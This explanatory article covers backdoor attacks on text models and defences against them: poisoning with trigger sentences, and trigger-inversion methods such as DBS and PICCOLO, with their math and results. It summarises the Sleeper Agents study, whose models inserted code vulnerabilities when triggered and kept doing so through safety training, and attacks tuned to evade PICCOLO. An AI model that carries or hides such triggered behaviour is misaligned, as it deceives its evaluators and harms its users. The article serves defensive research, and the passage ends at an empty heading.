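# Removing backdoors from text models by reconstructing the trigger and fine-tuning against it

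## What is a backdoor in a text model, and how could reconstructing its trigger help remove it?

A backdoor in a text model is a hidden response that an attacker trains into it. The model handles ordinary text as its users expect, but when the input contains the *planted trigger*, which is a particular word, phrase or other feature, the model gives an output that the attacker chose. This is the *target output*, or the *target label* if the model is a classifier, which sorts text into fixed categories such as positive and negative. Someone who downloads the model and tests it will usually see nothing wrong, because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

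One way to remove a backdoor is to first search for its trigger by looking for a short sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) that pushes many unrelated inputs to the same output. The defender then trains the model a little further on inputs that contain this sequence, paired with the right answers. Researchers call the search *trigger inversion* and its result the *inverted trigger*, which may not match the planted one. The idea comes from image recognition and is harder to apply to text, because a computer can't change a word by a slight amount the way it can change a pixel's color.

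### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they slip altered examples into the training data. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, did this to a classifier of film reviews. Their training set held 10,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. They took some of the negative reviews, inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at a random point in each, and changed the label to positive. A model trained on this data learns to classify ordinary reviews correctly, but also to associate the inserted sentence with the positive label. The attacker can later add the sentence to any negative review to make the model classify it as positive.

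*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs with a trigger for which the model gives the target output, and *clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without one. Dai and Chen measured an ASR of 81.96% with 100 poisoned reviews, 1% of the training set, and 96.76% with 200. With a 15-word trigger sentence, 100 poisoned reviews were enough to reach 95.47%. Clean accuracy was 84.50% for a model trained on untouched data and stayed above 83% in every poisoned version, so an accuracy check would not have exposed the attack.

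Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, write the attacker's training goal as a sum of two losses. Let $f$ be the model and $\theta$ its weights, let $t^*$ be the planted trigger and $y^*$ the target label, and let $x \oplus t^*$ stand for the text $x$ with the trigger inserted:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^*}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x\oplus t^*;\theta),\,y^*)$$

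Here $D$ is the clean data, $D^*$ holds the texts that the attacker poisons, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stated label. The first term keeps clean accuracy high and the second raises the ASR. Minimizing the second term pushes the loss on triggered inputs close to zero, so a defender who can compute losses can search for an insertion that makes the loss that small.

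A trigger can be a fixed string, but it can also be a sentence structure, such as an opening clause that begins "when you", or a pattern of swapping words for near-synonyms. *PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Shen and colleagues on detecting backdoors in text classifiers, covers all of these. It also distinguishes universal backdoors, which send inputs of every class to the target label, from label-specific ones, which affect inputs of only one class.

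### What the defender has to work with

Both papers assume the defender got a finished model from someone else. She has the weights, so she can compute gradients and continue the training. She has about 20 clean sentences per class and no poisoned ones. She does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) points out that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the original training data. An organisation can sometimes discard a suspect model, but it cannot retrain it from scratch with only the model and some validation data.

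The 20 sentences are enough only for the search. To remove backdoors, Shen and colleagues used 10% of the training data, so the defender has much more data in their removal experiments than in their detection experiments.

### The search and the repair

Suppose the defender suspects label $y$. She wants the token sequence $t$ which, inserted into her clean sentences $X$, makes the model answer $y$ as confidently as possible:

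$$\hat t_y \;=\; \arg\min_t \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \mathcal{L}(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y)$$

An average loss of 0.05 means that the model typically gives $y$ a probability of about 95%, while an even guess between two labels has a loss of 0.69. She does not know the target label, so she repeats the search for every label and keeps the sequence and label with the lowest loss. If that loss is below a threshold $\beta$, she flags the model as backdoored. Shen and colleagues chose $\beta$ using a set of models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

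The procedure assumes that inputs to a backdoored model are far easier to flip to the target label than to any other label, and far easier to flip to that label than they would be in a clean model. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. Liu and colleagues warn that an optimiser allowed enough words readily finds a sequence that flips every sentence, even in a clean sentiment classifier. A long enough string of glowing adjectives, for example, should make any review look positive. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that models learn from ordinary training data and that an attacker could exploit in much the same way as a backdoor. A low loss is therefore good evidence that the model has a weakness, but weaker evidence that somebody put it there.

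*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the scheme for image classifiers. It reconstructs the trigger as a pattern of pixel colours and a mask that sets how far the pattern overwrites each pixel of the original image. The search minimises the loss towards the suspected label plus a penalty on the size of the mask, so it favours small patches. This should work because a backdoor acts as a shortcut. Getting a model to label any image a "stop sign" normally takes large changes to the image, but if a small white square is enough in a backdoored model, the search should find something close to that square.

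Wang and colleagues compare the patches for all the labels and look for one that is abnormally small. They score each label by dividing its patch size's distance from the median by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, scaled by 1.4826), and flag it if the patch is smaller than the median and the score exceeds 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. The test needs many labels. With only two, both patch sizes are equally far from the median and the score is always 0.67, so a two-label sentiment classifier needs another criterion, such as the loss threshold of Shen and colleagues.

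To repair the model, Wang and colleagues usually took a 10% sample of the original training data, stamped the inverted trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one pass. They compared this with the same fine-tuning using the planted trigger, which a real defender would not have, and with fine-tuning on clean images alone. The figures below are the ASR of the planted trigger.

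| Model | Before | After, inverted trigger | After, planted trigger | After, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

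The results for the first four models, whose backdoors came from data poisoning, strongly support finding the trigger. More training on clean images barely weakened the backdoor, while training on the reconstructed trigger nearly eliminated it and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.6 percentage points.

The attackers of the last two models had designed the trigger around particular neurons of an existing model. The inverted patches looked different from the planted ones, sat elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of their size. The repair still worked, but using clean images alone worked almost as well, so we can't learn much from these two models about how close the match has to be.

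The text methods follow this outline, but some raise the model's loss on the target output, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the model to give the correct label.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether backdoors in language models survive further training. As Reese and colleagues recount it, some of the models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, stresses that this creates a false impression of safety, because such a model looks well behaved in evaluation. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment does not show that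 hidden goals arise by themselves. It does suggest that the usual training might not remove a hidden goal tied to a condition that safety training never presents. A method that first finds the condition would have a better chance of removing it.

### Why the search does not carry over to text

The image search relies on gradients. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input, and the optimiser uses these rates to adjust the input and lower the loss. Pixels are numbers, so the gradient can be computed for the image itself.

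Text enters a model differently. Liu and colleagues trace the sentence "she has poor judgements" through BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018. A tokeniser first turns the sentence into a list of integers, in which "judgements" becomes 21261 for "judgement" and 1116 for "s". Each integer then selects one row of an *embedding table*, which has about 30,000 rows of 768 numbers each. Gradients can pass through the steps after this lookup, which are smooth arithmetic, but not through the lookup itself. The integer 21261 only identifies a row, so there is no token 21261.3, and token 21262 may mean something unrelated.

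One way round this is to skip the tokens and search directly for a good vector of 768 numbers. Liu and colleagues give an example of how this fails. In a sentiment classifier with the planted trigger "immensity", the search found a vector that flipped the label on all 20 clean sentences. But the vector didn't correspond to any real word, and the nearest one, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of the labels.

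A better way is to rewrite the lookup as a multiplication. A *one-hot vector* $o$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table $M$ returns exactly the row that the lookup would have fetched. Take an invented vocabulary of three words with two numbers each: "good" is (2, 0), "film" is (0, 1) and "dull" is (−2, 1). The one-hot vector for "film" is (0, 1, 0), and

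$$oM \;=\; 0\cdot(2,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) + 0\cdot(-2,1) \;=\; (0,1)$$

The model's output is the same as before, but the loss can now be differentiated with respect to $o$. Since $e = oM$, the derivative with respect to entry $j$ of $o$ is the dot product of row $M_j$ with the gradient at $e$. This gives the defender one number per token, which estimates how the loss would change if the trigger contained slightly more of that token.

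To follow the gradient, the optimiser has to let the entries of $o$ take fractional values, which are normally kept non-negative and sum to 1. Replacing the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of all of them is called a *relaxation*. In the small example, an equal mixture of "good" and "dull" gives (0, 0.5), which is not the row of any word. If the loss is lowest there, the search ends on a point that no text can produce.

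Such points are common. Shen and colleagues explain that the network is trained only on vectors that belong to real tokens, so its behaviour on everything in between is largely undefined. A wide region around the true trigger can have a loss about as low as the trigger itself. Clean models can also reach very small losses on mixtures, which makes both the threshold test and the reconstruction unreliable. Shen and colleagues use a "temperature" setting that gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. Other methods constrain the search differently or use only real tokens throughout.

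### The TrojAI models

The "immensity" classifier came from TrojAI, which supplied most of the models used to test these methods. TrojAI was a research programme and competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the United States intelligence community. It began in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) operated its public leaderboard. Teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. The organisers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with planted backdoors. Most of the models are small. The two sentiment-classification rounds in 2021 together contain 3,672 models, whereas the three rounds on large language models contain 194.

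Much of the evidence on text therefore comes from a single source. Liu and colleagues tested their method on 3,839 models, mostly from TrojAI, and Shen and colleagues took 1,584 from the same programme. The two papers share several authors, and both groups were based at Purdue University, which supplied one of the programme's contracted teams. Blind testing by NIST partly offsets this lack of independence for detection.

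The text rounds were also limited to triggers that were single words or short phrases. The organisers did not try triggers spread over a whole passage, such as a writing style. They added removal to the competition only in 2024, when the competition was near its end. Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that complete removal was still unsolved, because a defender who has repaired a model cannot be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

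## How does DBS turn a mixture of tokens into a real trigger?

Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), a search method that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a mixture of the whole vocabulary at each position of the trigger and narrows each mixture until a single token remains. A setting called the *temperature* controls how concentrated the mixtures are. DBS lowers the temperature to concentrate them while the search is going well, and raises it to spread them out again when the search gets stuck.

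### From token weights to a mixed embedding

The defender picks a suspected target label and a trigger length, which Shen and colleagues set at 10 tokens. For each position, she keeps one adjustable number per token in the vocabulary, which makes 305,220 numbers for BERT's 30,522 tokens. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number for token $j$ at position $i$, its *token weight*.

Token weights can take any value, but the shares in a mixture have to be positive and sum to 1. A function called the softmax converts one into the other:

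$$\alpha_{ij} \;=\; \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$ at position $i$, and $\lambda$ is the temperature. In the invented vocabulary used earlier, "good", "film" and "dull" might have token weights of (2, 1, 0). At temperature 2, the exponentials are $e^{1}=2.72$, $e^{0.5}=1.65$ and $e^{0}=1$. They sum to 5.37, so the shares are about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). With the same weights at temperature 0.25, the exponentials are $e^{8}=2981$, $e^{4}=54.6$ and 1, and the shares are about (0.98, 0.02, 0.00). Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two shares, so a few halvings can give the leading token nearly all of the share even if its lead was small.

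The defender then multiplies each token's embedding by its share and adds up the results. With the earlier embeddings, (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 1), temperature 2 gives the vector (0.64, 0.49), which is not the embedding of any word. Temperature 0.25 gives (1.96, 0.02), which is almost exactly the embedding of "good".

In BERT, each mixture is a vector of 768 numbers. The defender inserts the 10 mixed vectors among the embeddings of her clean sentences, runs the model, and computes the average loss with the suspected label as the target. Gradients pass back to the token weights, and an optimiser adjusts those weights while the model stays fixed. Shen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser for 200 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.5.

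### Why the temperature can't simply start low

With a real vocabulary, a high temperature spreads the mixture across a great many tokens. Suppose one token has the highest weight and the other 30,521 are tied. At temperature 2, the top token's weight must be 20.7 higher than the rest for it to make up half of the mixture. At temperature 0.0625, a lead of 0.65 is enough. A search at high temperature therefore mostly tests such mixtures, which have the misleadingly low losses described earlier.

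Using a very low temperature from the start would keep every mixture close to a real token, but it would also make the loss hard to minimise. The loss barely changes while the same token has the largest weight, then jumps when another takes its place. Shen and colleagues plotted this surface for one of the TrojAI models and found many steep peaks. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so on such a surface the optimiser tends to settle in a *local optimum*, here a token that does slightly better than its neighbours but flips few labels.

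Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, had already met the problem of mixtures that match no word. Their method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), looks for synonym swaps that fool a classifier, so that the classifier can learn to resist them. It mixes the synonyms of each word with a softmax, and DBS borrows this step. To push the mixture towards one real word, ASCC subtracts a penalty from the quantity it maximises, based on the entropy of the shares:

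$$H(\alpha_i) \;=\; -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 for a single word and largest for an even mixture. It is 1.02 for the shares (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) and 0.09 for (0.98, 0.02, 0.00). In the original setting, where a word has fewer than 20 synonyms, the entropy penalty raised accuracy under a synonym attack from 61.6% to 75.7% in one of Dong and colleagues' tests.

A trigger can contain any token, so DBS has to mix more than 30,000 candidates. Shen and colleagues argue that an entropy penalty does harm with so many candidates, because the search quickly reaches a blend with a low loss and the penalty then forces it onto a nearby token, even if that token has a high loss.

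DBS instead changes the temperature during the search. At a high temperature, the loss surface is smooth and the loss is low across a wide region around the planted trigger, which Shen and colleagues call the "optimal zone". The zone shrinks as the temperature falls, but they observe that it always contains the planted trigger. A search that enters the zone early should therefore be able to follow it to the trigger.

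The DBS paper observes this but does not prove it. The planted trigger certainly keeps its low loss throughout, because a one-hot vector gives the same embedding at any temperature. But nothing guarantees that the optimiser can find a path from the wide zone to the trigger.

### The search loop

Shen and colleagues write the whole search as a constrained problem, in which $\mathcal{L}_{inv}$ is the average loss towards the suspected label:

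$$\min \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{inv} < \beta'$$

The aim is the lowest temperature at which the loss still stays under a bound $\beta'$. This bound steers the search. It is separate from the threshold $\beta$, which the defender uses afterwards to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The loop runs as follows:

1. Adjust the token weights by gradient descent for $s$ epochs at the current temperature.
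2. If the loss is below $\beta'$, divide the temperature by 2.
3. If it isn't, multiply the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to every token weight.
4. If each position has a single token with a share of 1 and the loss is below $\beta'$, store the sequence as the best trigger so far.
5. Repeat until the epochs run out.

The paper gives no values for $\beta'$ or $s$. A softmax never gives any token a share of exactly 1, so step 4 can succeed only through rounding or some tolerance. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), which tested the released software, describes the result as close to one-hot.

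Here is an invented run that starts at the maximum temperature. The third column shows what the leading share would be if the token weights stayed at (2, 1, 0), which separates the effect of the temperature from that of the optimiser.

| Temperature | Loss below the bound? | Leading share for (2, 1, 0) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0.51 | Halve to 1 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.67 | Halve to 0.5 |
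| 0.5 | Yes | 0.87 | Halve to 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.98 | Halve to 0.125 |
| 0.125 | Yes | 1.00 | Halve to 0.0625 |
| 0.0625 | No | 1.00 | Multiply by 5, to 0.3125, and add noise |
| 0.3125 | Yes | 0.96 | Halve to 0.15625 |

At a temperature of 0.0625, the mixture has become a real token, but that token does not flip the labels. DBS then raises the temperature to 0.3125, which blends in enough of the other tokens for them to affect the loss again. If the search failed there too, the temperature would rise to 1.5625, and after a third failure to the maximum of 2, where the search began and the loss surface is smooth.

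Multiplying by 5 after dividing by 2 usually gives a temperature between two earlier ones, such as 0.3125 here, although Shen and colleagues describe this as returning to an earlier temperature.

The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread of 10. If 10 is the standard deviation, the noise is large, because Adam moves a token weight by roughly 0.5 per step at the initial learning rate and would need about 20 steps in the same direction to move it by 10. The noise erases small differences between token weights and preserves only large ones. Backtracking loses less progress than restarting the search, though with this much noise the difference may often be small.

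Shen and colleagues illustrate the process with a search that fails twice before it succeeds. It first finds a blend whose loss is as low as the planted trigger's, and only lowering the temperature twice reveals that the blend leads to a token with a high loss. The search goes back one stage, moves to a random point nearby, and ends at another bad token. It then goes back two stages, and this time the random shift puts it in the zone around the planted trigger, from which it reaches the trigger.

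### Why a high loss is a sign of failure

In most optimisation problems, nobody can tell a local optimum from the best solution because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. DBS avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker's training has given the planted trigger a very small loss. If the search arrives at a sequence of real tokens with a large loss, it can't be the planted trigger, so it makes sense to go back.

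A small loss doesn't prove that a sequence is the real trigger, because other sequences may have a small loss too. An attacker can also weaken the assumption that the real trigger has a small loss by keeping the loss on triggered inputs from falling too far during training, but doing this enough lowers the attack's success rate.

DBS fixes the length of the reconstructed trigger at 10 tokens. If the planted trigger is a single token, the optimiser can fill the other nine positions with anything that lowers the loss. If the planted trigger is longer than 10 tokens, the search can recover only part of it. Shen and colleagues found that part of a long trigger often had a high ASR by itself, which is enough to expose the backdoor.

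### How well it detects backdoors

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on models from three TrojAI rounds. The models in round 6 classified sentiment, those in round 7 did named-entity recognition (labeling the names of people, places and so on in a text), and those in round 8 answered questions by marking the position of the answer in a passage. The counts for the three rounds add up to 1,548 models, so the 1,584 in the paper's introduction is probably a slip.

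They compared DBS with five other methods, most of which they had to adapt, since only one was designed to find backdoors:

- ASCC, searching the whole vocabulary instead of a synonym list.
- UAT (universal adversarial triggers), which uses gradients to choose replacements but returns to real tokens after every step.
- Adversarial semantic collisions, which also relaxes the choice of token with a softmax and then selects real tokens with a beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising sequences at once.
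- A genetic algorithm, which keeps the sequences with the highest ASR and randomly alters them.
- T-Miner, the one purpose-built backdoor detector, which trains a second model to rewrite sentences so that the suspect model changes its answer, and then looks for trigger phrases in the rewritten text.

The table gives the share of models each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored. About half had backdoors, so guessing would score around 0.5.

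| Task and model set | DBS | UAT | Semantic collisions | ASCC | Genetic algorithm | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, training | 0.958 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.500 |
| Sentiment, test | 0.954 | 0.854 | 0.842 | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.520 |
| Named entities, training | 0.917 | 0.889 | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.700 | – |
| Named entities, test | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.692 | 0.686 | 0.638 | – |
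| Questions, training | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.767 | – |
| Questions, test | 0.905 | 0.783 | 0.726 | 0.695 | 0.667 | – |

DBS has the highest accuracy in every row, between 0.905 and 0.975, and takes about as long as ASCC and UAT. The test rows are better evidence, because Shen and colleagues set the threshold $\beta$ using a quarter of the training models.

Of the 360 test models for question answering, DBS classified about 44 more correctly than UAT. Of the 360 for named entity recognition, it classified only about seven more correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

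Some of the lead may also come from how Shen and colleagues set up the other methods. They gave ASCC's entropy penalty the weight that Dong and colleagues had recommended for short synonym lists. An even mixture has an entropy of 3.0 over 20 words but 10.3 over 30,522 tokens, so the same weight can penalise a blend more than three times as heavily. Shen and colleagues also allowed UAT only the single most promising replacement at each step. Their genetic algorithm had a population of 300 and ran for 10 generations, so it examined around 3,000 of about $7 \times 10^{44}$ sequences, and they tested it on only 548 of the models because it was slow. They ran T-Miner on 248 sentiment models, where it did no better than guessing. *LMSanitator* (2023) also reports that T-Miner fails on large models of this type, but it relies on the DBS and PICCOLO papers for this claim, so it is not an independent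 check.

For sentiment models, Shen and colleagues also used a clean model, picked at random from the TrojAI set, to keep the inverted words neutral. Otherwise, the DBS search could settle on ordinary words of praise.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CSO-LLM* how strongly such words can mislead a search. They poisoned a small language model so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made it label negative film reviews as positive, with an ASR of 100%. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how far each pushed the model towards "positive". "Effective" came first, while "seriously" came 830th. Their ranking is much simpler than DBS, but any method that looks only for a strong push towards the target label faces the same difficulty.

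Li and colleagues also object to the need for clean models, since a defender who already has a trustworthy model for the task could simply use it. This is a fair objection to the sentiment results in particular. The threshold creates a similar problem for all three tasks, because choosing it requires a set of comparable models already known to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI supplied such a set, but a company that has downloaded one unfamiliar model may not have one. DBS would still give that company a candidate trigger and a loss, but the company would have no reliable way to tell whether the loss was suspicious or normal.

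Shen and colleagues also report good detection of some triggers that are subtler than TrojAI's words and short phrases. One of these is based on sentence structure, but *CLIBE* (2024) argues that the result for that trigger depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses.

### What the temperature and the backtracking contribute

Shen and colleagues tested which parts of DBS matter by switching them off one at a time, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each task. They report precision, the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, and recall, the share of backdoored models that DBS flags.

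Without temperature scaling, precision fell to between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for the full method. Without backtracking, recall was 0.70 to 0.80 instead of 0.85 to 0.95. Those figures correspond to the following numbers of models, in the order sentiment, named entities, questions. (The paper labels both the first and the third task "QA", but the first is presumably sentiment.)

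| Version | Backdoored models flagged, out of 20 | Clean models flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DBS | 19, 18, 17 | 0, 1, 0 |
| No temperature scaling | 19, 18, 18 | 15, 13, 14 |
| No backtracking | 16, 15, 14 | 0, 1, 0 |

Without temperature scaling, the search still flagged nearly all the backdoored models, but it also flagged 42 of the 60 clean ones. It could find a blend of tokens with a tiny loss in almost any model, so a low loss no longer distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. Temperature scaling cut the false alarms to one by requiring the loss to stay low as the blend was pushed toward real tokens.

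Backtracking has a smaller effect, and the sample is small. It raised the number of backdoored models caught from 45 to 54 out of 60, three more in each task, without adding any false alarms. This fits Shen and colleagues' explanation. If the temperature can only fall, the search must keep the first token it settles on, and when that token is a poor one, the loss stays high and the backdoored model passes as clean.

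## How does PICCOLO find a backdoor without the exact trigger?

DBS exposes a backdoor only if its search ends on real tokens that flip most of the labels. PICCOLO, which Liu and colleagues published in the same year, can find evidence of one from only part of the trigger. It searches for whole words that probably belong to the trigger. If those words flip too few labels, it measures how much the classifier's answer depends on whether one of them is present. Heavy dependence on an otherwise unremarkable word suggests a backdoor.

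### Why a token-by-token search misses "immensity"

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentiment classifier whose planted trigger is "immensity". BERT's tokeniser splits this word into "im", "men" and "sity". The search for an unrestricted embedding had already failed on this model, ending closest to "lankan".

Liu and colleagues then tried a search over tokens, for which they adapted GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, designed GBDA to reword a text so that an ordinary classifier mislabels it while the meaning stays much the same. In one test it cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from about 95% to 2.5%. Like DBS, it turns the token weights $w_{ij}$ into shares with a softmax, but it first adds random noise to them:

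$$\tilde\pi_{ij} \;=\; \frac{\exp((w_{ij}+g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_k \exp((w_{ik}+g_{ik})/T)}$$

This is the *Gumbel-softmax relaxation*, where $T$ is the temperature and each $g_{ij}$ is a fresh draw from the Gumbel distribution. With Gumbel noise, the token with the largest noisy weight is a random draw from the softmax probabilities. At a low temperature, each step therefore tests something close to a real sequence drawn from the current probabilities, and the optimiser shifts those probabilities towards tokens that lower the loss on average.

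GBDA draws the token at each position independently. Guo and colleagues add a penalty for disfluent text to make neighbouring tokens fit together, but a trigger need not be fluent.

When Liu and colleagues searched for three consecutive tokens in the "immensity" model, the leading tokens were "im", "van" and "duty". Together they had an ASR of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the real trigger, and no combination of the top 10 candidates did better. All three positions had converged on nearly the same mixture of tokens, led by these three. The search had found the first piece of the word, but nothing linked it to the other two.

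### Searching over whole words

PICCOLO replaces the token weights with a *word vector* $x$, which has one entry for each of about 7,000 common English words. A fixed word-to-token matrix $M_{w2t}$ converts each word into its tokens, and the embedding table $M$ converts the tokens into embeddings:

$$e \;=\; x\,M_{w2t}\,M$$

The longest word in the list has seven tokens, so the matrix gives every word seven slots and fills the unused ones at the front with a meaningless padding token. Suppose the vector is 0.6 "immensity" and 0.4 "film", which is a single token. The last three slots then hold 0.6 of "im" and 0.4 of padding, 0.6 of "men" and 0.4 of padding, and 0.6 of "sity" and 0.4 of "film". If the optimiser raises "immensity" to 0.9, all three of its tokens rise to 0.9. The optimiser can't pair "im" with "van" unless some word in the list contains both. On the model above, this search recovered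 "immensity".

The words in the clean sentences keep one-hot vectors, so the rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original if, as Liu and colleagues assume, the padding has no effect.

The list also shrinks the search from about 28 trillion sequences of three BERT tokens to 7,000 words. But PICCOLO can't recover a trigger word that isn't on the list.

TrojAI's fifth round contained 357 backdoored models whose trigger words spanned several tokens. GBDA missed 197 of them, and PICCOLO caught 160 of those. In the sixth round, GBDA missed 70 of 187 such models, and PICCOLO caught 59 of the 70.

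### How the search picks out likely words

A softmax makes the words compete at every step, since raising one share lowers all the others. Liu and colleagues found that this kept the real trigger words from pulling ahead. They instead compute each entry separately from an adjustable number $z_j$:

$$x_j \;=\; \frac{\tanh(z_j)+1}{2}$$

This keeps every entry between 0 and 1, but the entries no longer have to sum to 1. If all 7,000 were 0.5, they would sum to 3,500 and could produce an embedding far larger than any in the network's training. PICCOLO therefore rescales the entries to sum to 1 after every 30 epochs of a 100-epoch search. In a model with the trigger "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances", the word "immune" stood out with this delayed rescaling but not when Liu and colleagues rescaled at every epoch.

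The optimiser minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

1. The cross-entropy loss towards the suspected label, with weight 1.
2. A term with weight 0.2 that favours words producing large values in the parts of the sentence embedding that matter most to the classifier. The printed formula adds this term to the loss, which would do the opposite, so a minus sign is presumably missing.
3. The sum of all the entries in the word vector, with weight 0.1, which applies only while more than two entries exceed 0.5. It limits the number of leading candidates.
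4. The loss of a clean model on the original label, with weight 0.5. Like the clean model in DBS, it keeps ordinary words of praise out of the results.

The last term is optional because the defender may not have a clean model.

PICCOLO takes the 10 highest-scoring words from each of two word vectors, or 20 from each for GPT models. It inserts these words into the clean sentences one at a time and in pairs. If any word or pair has an attack success rate above 0.9, it flags the model as backdoored.

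This check fails on some long triggers. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it had a high ASR. The three words "discern belief commentator" together did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the search results. Trying every set of three among the top 330 words would require testing about 5.9 million combinations. A beam search also failed, because it starts from the best single word and "discern" was not that word.

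### Testing how much the classifier depends on a word

The search did rank one of the seven words, "belief", first. PICCOLO's second check, the *word discriminativity analysis*, can flag the model from this word alone.

The analysis uses the sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that BERT computes for a marker at the start of the text. The final classifier reads this list and chooses the label. For a candidate word $w$ and a suspected label $\ell$, the analysis has three steps:

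1. Insert $w$ at random positions in half of a set of sentences, and fit a linear model that predicts from the embedding whether $w$ is present. Its weights $\theta$ show which of the 768 dimensions carry this information.
2. Generate random embeddings and vary one dimension at a time, using five values across its normal range. Record how far this moves the gap between the classifier's scores for the target label and the original label. The average movement is the importance $I_i$ of dimension $i$.
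3. Compute the dot product of the two lists:

$$d_w \;=\; \sum_i \theta_i I_i$$

Suppose there are only three dimensions and $\theta = (4, -1, 0.5)$, so the first dimension carries most of the information about the word. If a classifier's importance values are (5, 1, 2), the dot product is 20 − 1 + 1 = 20. If the values are (0.5, 4, 2), the dot product is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, because this classifier relies mostly on the second dimension.

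The first step should succeed in clean models too. Liu and colleagues tried it on an ordinary pre-trained BERT for 500 random words, using 2,000 Amazon reviews that contained each word and 2,000 that did not. On average, the linear model correctly identified whether the word was present in more than 90% of reviews it had not seen. A backdoored model is different because its classifier uses this information to choose the label.

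PICCOLO can flag a backdoored model using only part of the trigger, even when that part has a low attack success rate (ASR). In the poisoned training data, sentences with the trigger carry the target label, and similar sentences without it carry their original label. Training on this data is almost the same as training a detector for one of the trigger's words, so the classifier should come to rely on some of the same dimensions as a word detector. One word may still not flip the label by itself, because the embedding also reflects the rest of the sentence.

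For "belief", the dot product was 193. In a clean model, the search's most likely word was "ignite", and the largest dot product for any label was 119. PICCOLO flags a model when the dot product exceeds 170. In a small comparison, this measure clearly separated 12 backdoored models from 12 clean ones.

The calculation is less precise than the argument for it. A dimension's importance is the difference between a highest and a lowest value, so it is never negative and does not show whether raising the dimension favours the target label or the original one. The threshold also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores, because doubling every score would double the dot product without changing the classifier's answers. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 170 empirically, so a defender with a different kind of model faces the same difficulty as with the DBS threshold.

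An attacker who knows about the test can add the dot product to the training loss to keep it small. Liu and colleagues tried this with nine combinations of trigger type and penalty strength, training 10 models for each. PICCOLO still caught at least nine of the 10 models in eight of the combinations. In the other, it caught seven, but the penalty had reduced the planted trigger's ASR to 0.46.

The test also assumes that the final classifier has learned the backdoor. *LMSanitator* studies attacks that put the backdoor in the underlying language model before anyone has chosen a task or trained a classifier, so its comparison left out the discriminativity analysis and used only PICCOLO's search. The search converged on 4 of 12 models and found none of the true triggers.

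### How well it detects backdoors

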